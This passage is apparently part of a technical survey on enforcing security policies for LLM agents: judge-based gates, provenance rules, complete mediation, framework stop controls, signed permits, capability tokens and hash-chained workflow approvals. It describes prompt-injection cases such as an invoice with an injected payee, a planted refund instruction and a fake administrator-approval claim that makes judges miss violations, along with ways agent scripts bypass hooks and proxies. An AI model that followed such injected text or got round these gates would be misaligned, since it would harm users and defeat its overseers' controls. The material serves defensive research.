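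P1 is harder because a judge can miss an email that contains personal data or cause the gate to block a harmless one. For any tolerated miss rate β, there is a lowest achievable false-block rate, which Ray writes as roc(β). By Theorem 2, no rule using the same information can achieve a lower one, whether it changes the threshold, combines several scores or adds more software around the judge. The theorem applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.

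An invented example shows why. Suppose a judge rates 1,000 emails, 100 of which would break P1.

| Judge's rating | Emails that break P1 | Harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 60 | 45 |
| Medium risk | 30 | 135 |
| Low risk | 10 | 720 |

A gate that blocks only the high-risk emails misses 40% of violations and blocks 5% of harmless emails. If it also blocks the medium-risk emails, it misses 10% of violations and blocks 20% of harmless emails. If it blocks a random half of the medium-risk emails, it misses 25% and blocks 12.5%. It has to block every email to catch every violation. A gate that uses only the ratings can't miss as few as 10% of violations while blocking fewer than 20% of harmless emails, because it can't distinguish between emails with the same rating.

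The chance of at least one miss also grows with the number of violating actions in a run. If an agent proposes ten violating emails and the gate misses each one independently with probability 10%, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

A judge may do better when it can see an instruction's source, but only if it can use that information. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls and text. In one case of each pair the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from untrusted tool output. A judge that sees only the action cannot distinguish them. When the judges could also see the source, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised case a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the rest.

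Ray also tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo. When Ray set the threshold for one of them, Gemma-2-9B, to miss at most 10% of violations, the gate blocked 78% of harmless tasks. With a 5% target, every judge's gate blocked everything, because the 35 violations were too few to calibrate a threshold that fine. Ray gave the judges the instructions without the surrounding context, so these figures may be too pessimistic for a real deployment.

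Attackers can make a judge miss more violations. When Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Two Claude models missed slightly fewer violations, but the change was within the margin of error. The claim has no effect on P2 or P3, because the counter that checks them doesn't read the text.

### Blocking changes what the agent proposes next

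When a gate blocks an action, the agent usually carries on and may try something else. Logs from runs without a gate contain no such reactions, so they can be a poor guide to how well a gate will work.

Ray proves this with two hypothetical systems that behave the same way when nothing blocks them and get the same scores from the judge. After a block, one system makes only a harmless proposal, while the other may propose a new violation. A gate for the second system has to keep blocking to stay safe, which also stops more harmless actions. Nobody can tell from the ungated logs and scores which system they have.

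Ray then ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo attack cases with and without a gate. A strict gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls, and user task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In the office workspace, where no attack had succeeded without the gate, completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. A lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and allowed 30 successful attacks, a reduction that was not statistically significant.

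A second experiment compared the outcomes of the same 389 cases with and without each gate. For the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when it was off, and 5 only when it was on. For the lighter gate, 29 succeeded only when it was off, and 22 only when it was on. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate on as proof that blocking steered the agent into them.

Some of these 5 cases may be random variation. Without any gate, the same 389 cases produced 45 successful attacks in the first experiment and 38 in the second. Such variation is too small to explain the strict gate's benefit, but 5 cases are weak evidence that the gate created new attacks.

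### Rules written by hand and rules written by a model

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced an early language for writing such policies. Each rule specifies an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response to enforce. In one example, when an agent is about to transfer money, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the model examine its own plan. The last of these isn't deterministic enforcement, because it returns the decision to the model.

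Wang and colleagues tested the language on, among other things, a robot agent that did household tasks. Without the rules, the agent completed some hazardous tasks in nine of ten categories, including 79% of those that involved breaking or dropping things. With the rules, it completed no hazardous tasks, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

However, Wang and colleagues had written these rules from descriptions of the hazards, so the result of zero shows that rules can stop dangers their author already knows about. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for this agent instead, they caught about 71% of the hazards.

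*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also has a model write the rules, but a deterministic check controls later changes to them. A Progent policy lists tool calls to allow or forbid, with conditions on their arguments. Forbidding rules take priority, and the gate blocks any call that no rule allows. The conditions refer only to the current call, so a rule can't test a running total such as the one in P2.

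In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The model's first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent then reads that it should summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes a wider policy. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes a narrower policy that allows messages only to that account.

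The software uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all be true at once, to check whether each new policy allows only calls that the old one allowed. If so, the new policy takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval. For example, one of the emails might contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Even if that instruction leads the model to propose permission to send email, the permission can't take effect without approval.

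On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. In that test, Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the drop came from the quality of the policies the model wrote, not the approval requirement. The first policy, without updates, reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer's workload might be manageable.

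*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that malicious tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen the restrictions. That is a fair criticism of automatic approval. If a person reviews the updates, the protection depends on them noticing when an update allows more than the task needs, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users will sometimes get this wrong.

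### Rules about where information came from

A rule that looks only at the current call can't tell whether an email contains secrets from a file the agent read ten steps earlier. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, address this with a monitor called FORGE. It records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with links showing which events may have influenced which others. The policy is written in Datalog, a rule language from database research whose core evaluation always finishes. One rule is:

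`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

Under this rule, the monitor denies action a if the action sends something outside the organisation, may have been influenced by untrusted content, and may carry sensitive data. Other rules pass the "tainted" and "secret" labels along the links, however long the chain. Any denial overrides any permission.

FORGE's graph is conservative. It treats each model output as depending on every message in the history the model received, because nobody can tell which messages the model used. An agent that has read both an untrusted document and a secret file therefore can't send any external email based on that history, even a harmless one. As with Schneider's rule about messages and files, the monitor enforces a stricter rule than "don't leak the secret".

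On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues added FORGE to a prompt-based defence that repeats the user's request to the model. This reduced attack success from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced benign utility from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter information-flow policy, benign utility was only 33.2%.

Rules can also help an agent complete its tasks. In simulated airline customer service, with rules on matters such as cancellations and baggage, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. FORGE returns an explanation when it blocks an action, which probably helped agents correct their mistakes.

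### Permissions that run out

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) deals with permissions that an agent uses up, such as permission to send one email. Widening such a permission can block a legitimate task and also allow something the company never wanted. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the gate counts each deletion against the first permission on its list that fits. Someone then widens the permission for B, which is first on the list, to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time.

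Agenra checks whether a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. Shivakumar and colleagues tested this on 51 revisions they had written themselves. The checks approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that broke one. A revision that preserves every old sequence can still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two blocks nothing that was allowed before, but it also allows a second email.

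The part of Agenra that checks each call is compiled from Lean, a language for writing programs together with machine-checked proofs about them, so the proofs apply to the code that makes the decision, not just to a mathematical model of it. Among other things, they show that the use of each permission stays within its own limit and that an argument came from the operation the policy requires. The gate counts a call against the permission's limit before the tool runs, and the call still counts if the tool fails, so an agent can't get extra attempts by causing errors.

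### A missing rule stays missing

All of these guarantees depend on things outside the proofs. Agenra's proofs assume that calls run one at a time. They also assume that ordinary Python code correctly translates the policy and runs the tool that Lean approved, that tools do only what they declare, and that the data is labelled correctly. FORGE's guarantee requires complete mediation and an accurate record of events. Progent's proof shows that permissions can't grow without approval, but not that the original permissions were right.

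The largest assumption is that the policy is correct and complete. Palumbo and colleagues let a model translate written instructions into Datalog, but they warn that the translation isn't guaranteed to be correct and may leave out a condition. They recommend checking that every instruction has a rule and every rule has a basis in the instructions, but these checks can't find a requirement missing from the instructions.

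The effect of leaving out a rule depends partly on what the gate does when no rule applies. Progent and Agenra block the call, so a missing permission stops a legitimate task and somebody will probably complain. Wang and colleagues' language lets the action proceed, so a hazard that no rule covers may go unnoticed until it causes damage.

Blocking by default doesn't help if an existing permission is too broad. In one of Shivakumar and colleagues' examples, an agent has to remove the private fields from a report and send the result to Alice. The original policy required only that the text be labelled public, so the agent could send her unrelated public text. They added a rule that the text must come from the tool that removes private fields, but the agent could still run that tool on an attacker's document and send Alice the output. Another rule closed this gap by requiring the tool's input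 to be the report itself. Agenra enforced each version of the policy correctly.

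## Making sure every action reaches the gate

A gate can apply its rules only to actions that reach it. Whether every action does, a property called complete mediation, depends largely on where engineers put the gate. They can put it inside the agent framework's process, in a proxy between the agent and its tool servers, or at the boundary of the machine the agent runs in.

### One script, three places for the gate

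Suppose an employee asks an agent to add up a folder of invoices and post the total to the company's accounting service. The agent writes a short script and runs it with a shell tool.

A hook inside the framework's process is a function that the framework calls before each tool call. It receives the tool's name, its arguments and any other information the framework has, such as the user's identity. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the hook receives two calls, one to write the file and one to run the command. Once the script starts, it reads files and opens connections through the operating system, and the framework doesn't call the hook for either. *ActPlane* (2026), a paper on enforcing agent policies in the operating system, points out that this is true of any subprocess or compiled program that a tool starts.

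The hook could inspect the script before allowing it to run. However, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) show in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* that if tools can be arbitrary programs, no checker can decide for every tool whether it will ever attempt a forbidden effect. A cautious checker can reject every script it can't clear, but it will reject some harmless ones too.

The hook is also fairly easy to alter, because it runs with the same permissions as the agent. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) traces this weakness to the way agent software treats the model as a cooperative component, whereas an operating system is designed for programs that may be hostile. Agents therefore gained the functions of an operating system first, and the protections came later, "mostly as advice rather than enforcement".

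A proxy is harder to alter if it runs under a separate account or on another machine. Many agents call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for describing tools and sending requests to the servers that run them. A proxy on that route receives the full request, so it can still apply a rule about amounts or recipients. However, *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that MCP defines how agents communicate and gives no guarantees about execution. The script can bypass the proxy by connecting directly to the accounting service.

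When only the proxy holds the password for the accounting service, the service will reject the script's request anyway. Where a company keeps its credentials therefore matters a great deal, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

A gate at the boundary of the machine handles every outgoing connection, whichever program opened it, so it does cover the script. Programs inside can't alter it unless they break out of the machine. But it receives network addresses and encrypted data, from which it can't tell what the script is posting. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this a semantic gap and compares it to a web browser. The operating system can control which files the browser writes, but only the browser can control which cookies go to which site. A boundary gate also has no control over what happens inside the machine, so the script could still delete the invoices. (*Kairos* uses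 this kind of boundary, around a small virtual machine.)

Engineers can easily overestimate how much a gate covers. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gate built into an operating system for agents. The paper's first version claimed that the gate mediated all 123 paths from the agent to the system, but the author has withdrawn that claim. A recount in July 2026 found 59 paths, 43 of them mediated, and the paper lists six system-call paths that still have no gate.

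### Stop controls that let some actions through

Agent frameworks have built-in controls for stopping an agent, including approval pauses, cancellation and time limits. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these controls prevent an agent's actions from taking effect in five Python frameworks and the JavaScript version of one of them, LangGraph.

Khan first set out what an operator would expect. No action that needs approval should run between the pause and the decision, and a rejected action should never run. Resuming a paused run shouldn't repeat an action, and nothing should happen after the operator is told the run has stopped. The frameworks don't formally promise any of this. Khan inferred these expectations from the names of the controls, their documentation and common advice to developers.

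Each test was a tiny workflow of ordinary functions with no language model, so the results did not depend on chance. The functions wrote to a log at the moment an effect would have happened, and Khan decided in advance which log entries would count as a failure. In the approval test, one branch asked for approval while another branch in the same step performed an action.

| Framework | Parallel action ran during approval pause | Action ran twice after resuming | Action ran after cancellation | Action ran after reported timeout |
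|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | yes | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | no | yes | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | yes | no |
| CrewAI | no approval pause | no result | yes | no |
| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose the invoice agent proposes the payment and the email in the same step, and only the payment needs approval. The payment waits, but the email goes out at once. If the employee then rejects the payment, the colleague has already received an email about it.

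Khan confirmed this pattern in 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the approval request, in the same step, took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same path did. The approval therefore holds back the actions that follow it, which some developers may think is all it should do. CrewAI has no such pause, because it asks for human feedback only after a tool has run.

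LangGraph repeated actions because it resumes by restarting the interrupted step from the beginning, including anything the step did before the pause. The three frameworks that passed this test keep a record of completed work. In Python, the cancellation failures happened because tools on background threads kept running after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. CrewAI passed the timeout test only because it reported the timeout late, after the action had taken effect.

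Khan then ran four language models on three tasks in LangGraph. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The count ranged from none for DeepSeek's model to 133 of 300 for GPT-4o.

That 18% is a poor guide to everyday risk, because Khan chose the three tasks for their tendency to trigger the problem, and the test workflow put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark, GPT-4o proposed several changes at once in 9 of the 52 batches that contained a sensitive action, and Claude never did. Khan calls the everyday gap "latent", but prompt injection can make it much more common. When GPT-4o read a support ticket with a planted refund instruction, it produced the risky combination of calls in 95 of 100 runs.

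### How SoundGate holds, refuses and releases

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a small program that runs outside the framework. Developers put a wrapper around each tool, which takes 22 lines of Python. The wrapper asks SoundGate for permission and performs the action only if the answer is "release". Each request names the run, gives a key that identifies the action, and states whether the action needs approval. SoundGate enforces four properties (unrelated to Ray's policies with similar names):

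- **P1:** it holds an action that needs approval until someone decides.
- **P2:** it never releases a rejected action, even if the agent submits it again.
- **P3:** it releases each action at most once per run, so a restarted step can't repeat a payment.
- **P4:** once someone cancels a run, it refuses all further actions from that run, including late ones from background threads.

With the wrappers in place, SoundGate prevented all the failures Khan had found in the six frameworks. When Khan repeated the 1,200 model runs, it let no action through during the pause. In a small test on 20 τ-bench tasks with automatic approval, it released all 20 legitimate changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each.

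SoundGate holds individual actions rather than whole runs, so if nobody has marked the email as needing approval, SoundGate will release it while the payment is still waiting. Developers also have to choose the keys well. If a restarted step generates a new key, SoundGate can't detect the repeat, and if two different payments share a key, it blocks the second. A company would still need a policy gate to check whether the amount and recipient are right, because SoundGate doesn't.

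Khan checked the logic of SoundGate with formal verification tools and found no difference between the running code and the verified model over 12 million random operations. Earlier testing and checking had found two bugs, one of which could have released the same action twice.

### From a coding convention to a closed network

SoundGate's properties apply only to actions that tools submit to it before executing them. Khan describes several ways to meet that condition, and they differ a lot in strength.

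The weakest way to make sure every action reaches the gate is to rely on developers to put the wrapper where the framework calls its tools. If they forget one tool, calls to that tool run without authorization, and probably nobody notices.

A code checker can catch some of these mistakes. Developers register the functions that have outside effects, and the checker looks for direct calls to them that bypass the wrapper. It can't find calls determined at run time or calls inside third-party libraries, so Khan describes it only as a best-effort aid.

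A much stronger method is to run the tools in a Linux network namespace, an isolated set of network connections, where they can reach only the gate. If somebody forgets to wrap a tool, it gets a "network is unreachable" error the first time it tries to connect, so the mistake breaks the tool instead of leaving an unnoticed security hole. Khan ran all five Python frameworks this way. The repairs still worked, and the operating system blocked the unwrapped tool's connection.

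With wrappers alone, SoundGate could hold the command that starts the invoice script, but once it released that command, the script could connect to anything. Inside the namespace, the script's own connections fail too. The namespace doesn't restrict file changes or communication with other programs on the same machine, so Khan adds kernel rules for those.

These tests used scripted agents and simulated effects. A trusted component outside the namespace would have to send a real payment, because the tool has no route to the bank even after SoundGate releases the payment.

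### Faramesh and the claim that nothing gets past

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate, the Action Authorization Boundary, as "non-bypassable by construction". The gate sits between the agent's proposed action and any system that could carry it out. Like Uchibeke's function, it can permit an action, deny it or defer it for human approval. Approval changes the recorded state rather than releasing the action directly, and the gate then evaluates the action again.

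Software converts the agent's raw tool call to a canonical form, an encoding in which equal actions give equal bytes, and the gate evaluates that form. The form has seven fields: the actor, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, the "blast radius" (how much the action could affect) and the context. It leaves out the agent's reasons for the action.

In Fatmi's example, one tool call is a request to "deploy" the payments service to "prod", and another is a request to "release" payments to "production". Both become the same canonical action, with "deploy" as the operation and "production" as the environment. The software computes the same digest, a short fingerprint of the canonical form, for both. A rule about production deployments therefore applies whichever tool the agent uses.

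This works only if somebody has defined "release" and "deploy" as the same operation. If the conversion treats two different actions as the same, permission for one will also cover the other. The canonical form can describe the command that starts the invoice script, but it can't show what the script will do, and Fatmi puts hidden side effects of tools outside the design's scope.

The claim that nothing can bypass the gate is partly true by definition, because Fatmi classes any system with a path around the gate as "non-conformant". The claim also depends on how a company deploys the gate, since Fatmi assumes that the gate is on every path to execution and that the systems carrying out actions obey it. If a company builds the gate into the agent's own process, which Fatmi allows, the claim also assumes that nobody has tampered with the host.

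The claim that every action reaches the gate is best supported when the systems that execute actions reject any request without a signed permit for its exact digest. Fatmi tested an executor like this, and none of 10,000 direct calls succeeded. Fatmi calls this check optional in one section of the paper and mandatory in another.

The coverage figures are also puzzling. Fatmi defines coverage as the share of attempts that either had a valid permit or did not execute, and reports 99.93% in normal operation. Taken literally, this means about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced on purpose, but a gate that nothing can bypass should have stopped those too.

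### A proof that assumes nothing about the model

David and colleagues make similar assumptions but state them as conditions of their theorem. In their example, a security firm uses an agent to test a client's websites. The agent may send up to 10,000 requests to the client's subdomains, using only GET and HEAD, two web request types meant for reading. It may not touch local files or start programs, and it may send its reports only to the firm's dashboard.

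These limits form a contract. The software turns each attempted effect into an event that records its type, its parameters, the time and the agent responsible. The gate allows the event only if it passes five checks:

1. The target is in scope.
2. The contract allows this kind of effect.
3. No rule specifically forbids it.
4. The running total stays within the budget.
5. Any declared disclosure goes to an approved recipient.

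If a page on the client's site redirects the agent to another company's domain, the gate allows the first request but blocks the second.

The main theorem is short:

Run_C(P) ⊨ C, for every finite P

P is any sequence of events the agent might propose, C is the contract, Run_C(P) is the sequence that the gate lets through, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The proof goes one event at a time. An empty history satisfies the contract. Suppose the history so far also satisfies it. The gate either denies the next event, which leaves the history unchanged, or allows it because it passes all five checks.

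Because P can be any sequence, the proof holds however the model behaves, even if an attacker has hijacked the model or the model is deceiving its operators. David and colleagues checked the proof in Lean.

Like Bhattarai and Vu's theorem, David and colleagues' theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, and the difficult part is meeting its conditions. Every real effect has to produce an event that describes it correctly. That event has to reach the gate before the effect happens, and a denial has to stop the effect. The software also has to declare every disclosure that the contract is meant to control. Lean checks none of these conditions, and David and colleagues didn't build an enforcement system to test them. They state that the theorem no longer applies if a tool can act without going through the gate.

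These conditions also restrict where the gate can go. To enforce "GET and HEAD only", the gate has to read the request type, which encryption hides from the kernel and from a gate at the machine's boundary. The gate therefore has to run where the request is readable, such as in a tool wrapper or a suitable web proxy. Even there, the event doesn't include the request's content, so the theorem doesn't cover secrets hidden inside a permitted request.

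The example contract avoids the script problem by forbidding the agent to start programs. A company that wanted to allow the invoice script would need both a proxy that can read the script's requests and a boundary that prevents the script from bypassing the proxy.

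## Signed permission for an action or a planned workflow

Fatmi's test executor rejected every request that lacked a signed permit, so calls that bypassed the gate had no effect. Signatures suit this because a service can check one without trusting the agent or the network that carried the request. A permit can cover one action, a fixed sequence of actions, or any later purchase within stated limits.

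### Digests and canonical form

Suppose the employee approves a payment of 500 dollars to the supplier's account, and the software stores it as:

`{"amount": 500, "payee": "ACME-001"}`

A cryptographic hash function turns these bytes, or any other data, into a digest of fixed length (often 256 bits). The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. A good hash function is also collision-resistant, which means nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. A service that holds the digest of the approved payment can therefore check a proposed payment by hashing it and comparing the digests.

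The digest depends on the exact bytes, so if another program writes the same payment with the payee before the amount, the service will reject it even though the employee approved it. The usual solution is to put every action into canonical form before hashing it, as Fatmi's gate does. *AP2 Mandates* (2026), part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for shopping agents, requires a published scheme for this, which sorts the fields and fixes the spacing and number format.

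### What a valid signature shows

The signer uses a private key to produce a digital signature for particular bytes, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for bytes that its owner never signed, so if an attacker changes the payee in a signed payment, the check fails.

A valid signature therefore shows that somebody with access to the key authorized exactly those bytes, but not that the action is wise. If the employee copies the attacker's account number from the invoice and signs the payment, the signature is still valid. If the agent itself can use the employee's key, the signature doesn't even show that the employee saw the payment.

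A signature also stays valid when someone copies it. A permit that should work only once, or only today, needs an identifier and an expiry time in the signed data, and the service has to record the permits it has already accepted.

### From capabilities to macaroons

Hardy's capabilities each name a resource and carry permission to use it. They relied on an operating system to keep programs from forging them. When the agent, the policy software and the bank run on different machines, no single operating system can prevent forgery, so cryptography has to be used instead.

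Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons, an early form of signed permission for cloud services, in 2014. A server creates a macaroon by hashing an identifier with a secret key, which produces a tag. Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a restriction, such as "only payments to ACME-001". They hash the restriction, using the current tag as the key, and pass the macaroon on with the new tag in place of the old one. The recipient can add more restrictions but can't remove one, because that would require the earlier tag. The server can use its secret key to recompute the sequence of tags and check the last one.

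The employee's software could therefore take a macaroon that allows all payments and give the agent a much narrower one without contacting the bank. However, checking a macaroon requires the secret key, and anyone with that key can also create new macaroons.

### A token for each request

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) builds on capabilities and macaroons but uses public-key signatures. The agent reaches its tools only through a wrapper, which requests a capability token for each call. A policy engine decides whether to issue the token, which is signed, short-lived and grants one narrowly described permission. A separate gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool.

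The token has 13 fields. With values based on a sample banking policy, a token for the invoice payment would contain:

| Fields | Value |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | a unique code |
| Agent, session | the invoice agent, its current session |
| Action, resource | write, bank transfers |
| Declared intent | pay a bill |
| Agent's trust score | 0.8 |
| Time of issue, expiry | 30 seconds apart |
| Number of calls allowed | 1 |
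| Prerequisites | permission to read the balance |
| Exclusion groups | financial writes |
| Audit reference | the log entry for this decision |

The policy engine issues the token only if seven conditions hold:

1. The system has not sandboxed the agent for suspicious behaviour.
2. The requested tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. The sensitive arguments come from an acceptable source.
4. The policy allows the declared intent for this tool.
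5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds a valid token for every prerequisite in the same session.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination, such as access to sensitive data together with a way to send it outside.

These conditions can conflict. A tool that checks the policy before use found that no agent could ever get permission to delete a customer, because the prerequisite for that permission was also one of its exclusions.

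The declared intent is a weak check because the model supplies it. A hijacked model can describe a theft as paying a bill. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that intent does not prove good behaviour, and use it to tie a token to a purpose that the policy already permits.

When the agent presents the token, the gateway verifies the signature and checks that the token hasn't expired or been revoked and still has calls left. It also checks that the right agent is presenting it for the right action and resource. Issuing a token takes a median of 67 microseconds and verifying one takes 80, so the delay is negligible.

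The 13 fields don't include the call's arguments. The policy engine checks the payee before it issues the token, but the token would also be valid for a transfer to another payee. AgentCap relies on its wrapper, which it treats as trusted, to send the gateway the same arguments the engine checked.

*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) proposes tying each permission to a digest of the tool, arguments and destination, so that changing any of them would invalidate the permission. The proposal is a single-author Internet-Draft, which is a working document and not a standard. It leaves the encoding to each implementation, so two programs could compute different digests for the same action.

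### The invoice with an injected payee

AgentCap's third condition checks sensitive arguments using provenance, the record of which source a value came from. The policy's author lists the sensitive arguments and labels each source as trusted or untrusted. The user's request is trusted, and free text from documents is untrusted. The engine rejects a sensitive argument if it appears only in untrusted sources.

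Suppose the company keeps a register of suppliers' accounts, which the policy labels as trusted. The agent reads the invoice, looks up the supplier, checks the balance, and then follows the injected sentence. It proposes to send 500 dollars to the attacker's account and declares that it is paying a bill. The tool, intent, trust score and prerequisite all pass the engine's checks. But the attacker's account number appears only in the invoice, so the engine issues no token and the payment can't run. A payment to the supplier's genuine account would pass because that number is in the register, even though it also appears on the invoice.

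The outcome depends on the labels. Without the register, the genuine account number would also appear only in the invoice, so the engine would block both payments. If the author forgot to label the invoice text as untrusted, the payment to the attacker could go through.

The sample policy also treats only the recipient as sensitive. An injected sentence that changed only the amount, to 5,000 dollars, would pass, and the policy language has no field for a maximum amount. Marking the amount as sensitive would help because the employee's request mentions 500 dollars.

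A blocked attempt to steal money can also delay the real payment. By default, an agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 and loses 30% of its current score after each denial. One denial reduces the score to 0.56, but the sample policy requires 0.8 for sending money. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the remaining gap between the score and 1, so the agent would need 79 normal outcomes before it could pay the supplier.

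Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 trust settings, and none of them blocked a legitimate request. But in one of those settings, agents began with a score of 0.6, so the tested request can't have required a score of 0.8.

### Delegation that can only narrow authority

An agent may need to pass a permission to another agent that does part of the work. In AgentCap, the agent that delegates signs a new token, which has to satisfy

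a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Here a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls allowed, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed. The primes mark the new token's values. A supervisor that may make three transfers in the next minute can let a worker make one transfer in the next 30 seconds, but not four transfers or one tomorrow. Because d gets smaller with each delegation, every chain of delegation must end.

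The gateway checks each link from the worker's token back to the policy engine's signature, and revoking any link invalidates the chain. In controlled tests, it rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or use it in an unrelated session.

The formula requires the resource to stay the same, so a supervisor with access to all bank transfers can't use it to give a worker access to only one supplier's account. A macaroon can carry that restriction. Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation can branch, and the formula compares each new token only with its parent. It would therefore let a supervisor allowed three transfers give three to each of two workers, unless the gateway also keeps a shared count.

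### AgentCap's results

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks meant to cause direct harm or steal data.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
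| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 65.4% |

When no attack was present, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks on AgentDojo by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, the reductions were 11.7 and 5.9 points. Each condition was run only once on a small sample (3.1 points is three of AgentDojo's 97 tasks), so these differences could easily change if the tests were repeated. Most of the falls in attack success, however, are too large for chance to explain.

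The policies could have had gaps despite the zeros for GPT-5.4. With GPT-4o, some attacks succeeded because the policy didn't treat an argument as sensitive or had left a field unlabelled. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao finalized the policies before the tests, so those gaps were probably still there when GPT-5.4 ran, but no attack got through them. The other successful attacks only aimed to make the agent write something in its answer, which a gate on tool calls can't prevent.

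The utility figures may also overstate how well AgentCap would do in ordinary use, because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from descriptions of the benchmark's own tools and user tasks. A company usually has to write its policy before it knows what employees will ask for. With GPT-4o, AgentCap completed 78.4% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and Progent completed 68.0%, but the comparison is less informative because a model wrote Progent's policies during the run.

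### Signing the whole plan in advance

AgentCap approves or rejects each call when the agent proposes it. With Neural Cryptographic Services (NCS), a person approves the whole sequence of steps before the agent starts. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026) designed NCS for organisations with fixed procedures, such as finance departments, and describe it in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*.

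Each step is a block that names a tool and fixes some or all of its arguments. The block can let other arguments vary within limits, for instance by listing the permitted values. Software puts the blocks into canonical form and links them with digests, and the person signs once, at the head of the chain.

For the invoice task, the employee might approve three steps: read the invoice, pay 500 dollars to ACME-001, and email the receipt to the colleague. An extra block at the beginning holds the text of the request and doesn't run anything. The software builds the chain from the end:

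| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Block 4 | The email step, then a row of zeros that marks the end |
| Block 3 | The payment step, then the digest of block 4 |
| Block 2 | The reading step, then the digest of block 3 |
| Block 1 | The text of the request, then the digest of block 2 |
| Head | The digest of block 1, the number of blocks (4), and the signature on both |

Every block except the last is B′ᵢ = canon(Tᵢ) ‖ H(B′ᵢ₊₁), where Tᵢ is the step, canon puts it into canonical form, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The blocks have to be computed from last to first because each contains the digest of the one after it.

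When the workflow runs, a controller outside the model verifies the signature and records the expected digest of block 1. It then hashes block 1, compares the result with the expected digest, and reads the next expected digest from the block. It repeats these steps for each later block, but also releases that block's step to the agent and allows only a tool call that fits the step. The controller moves to the next block only after that call has gone through.

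If someone deletes the payment block, the controller receives block 4 after the agent reads the invoice. Its digest doesn't match the expected digest of block 3, so the session stops. Swapping two blocks fails for the same reason. This check matters more when one step protects another. In Weng and colleagues' example, a finance reviewer has to approve a quarterly report before the agent submits it, and an attacker might want to skip the review.

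If the attacker changes the payee in block 3, that block's digest no longer matches the one stored in block 2. The attacker could update block 2, but then its digest wouldn't match the one in block 1, and updating block 1 would invalidate the signed head. To get the change accepted, the attacker would have to forge the signature or find two blocks with the same digest.

A sentence injected into the invoice can lead the model to propose a different payment, but it doesn't alter any block. The controller rejects that call because it doesn't fit block 3.

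The chain can't make the later steps happen. If the email step fails, the payment has already gone out, and NCS doesn't reverse it.

### When two arguments count as equal

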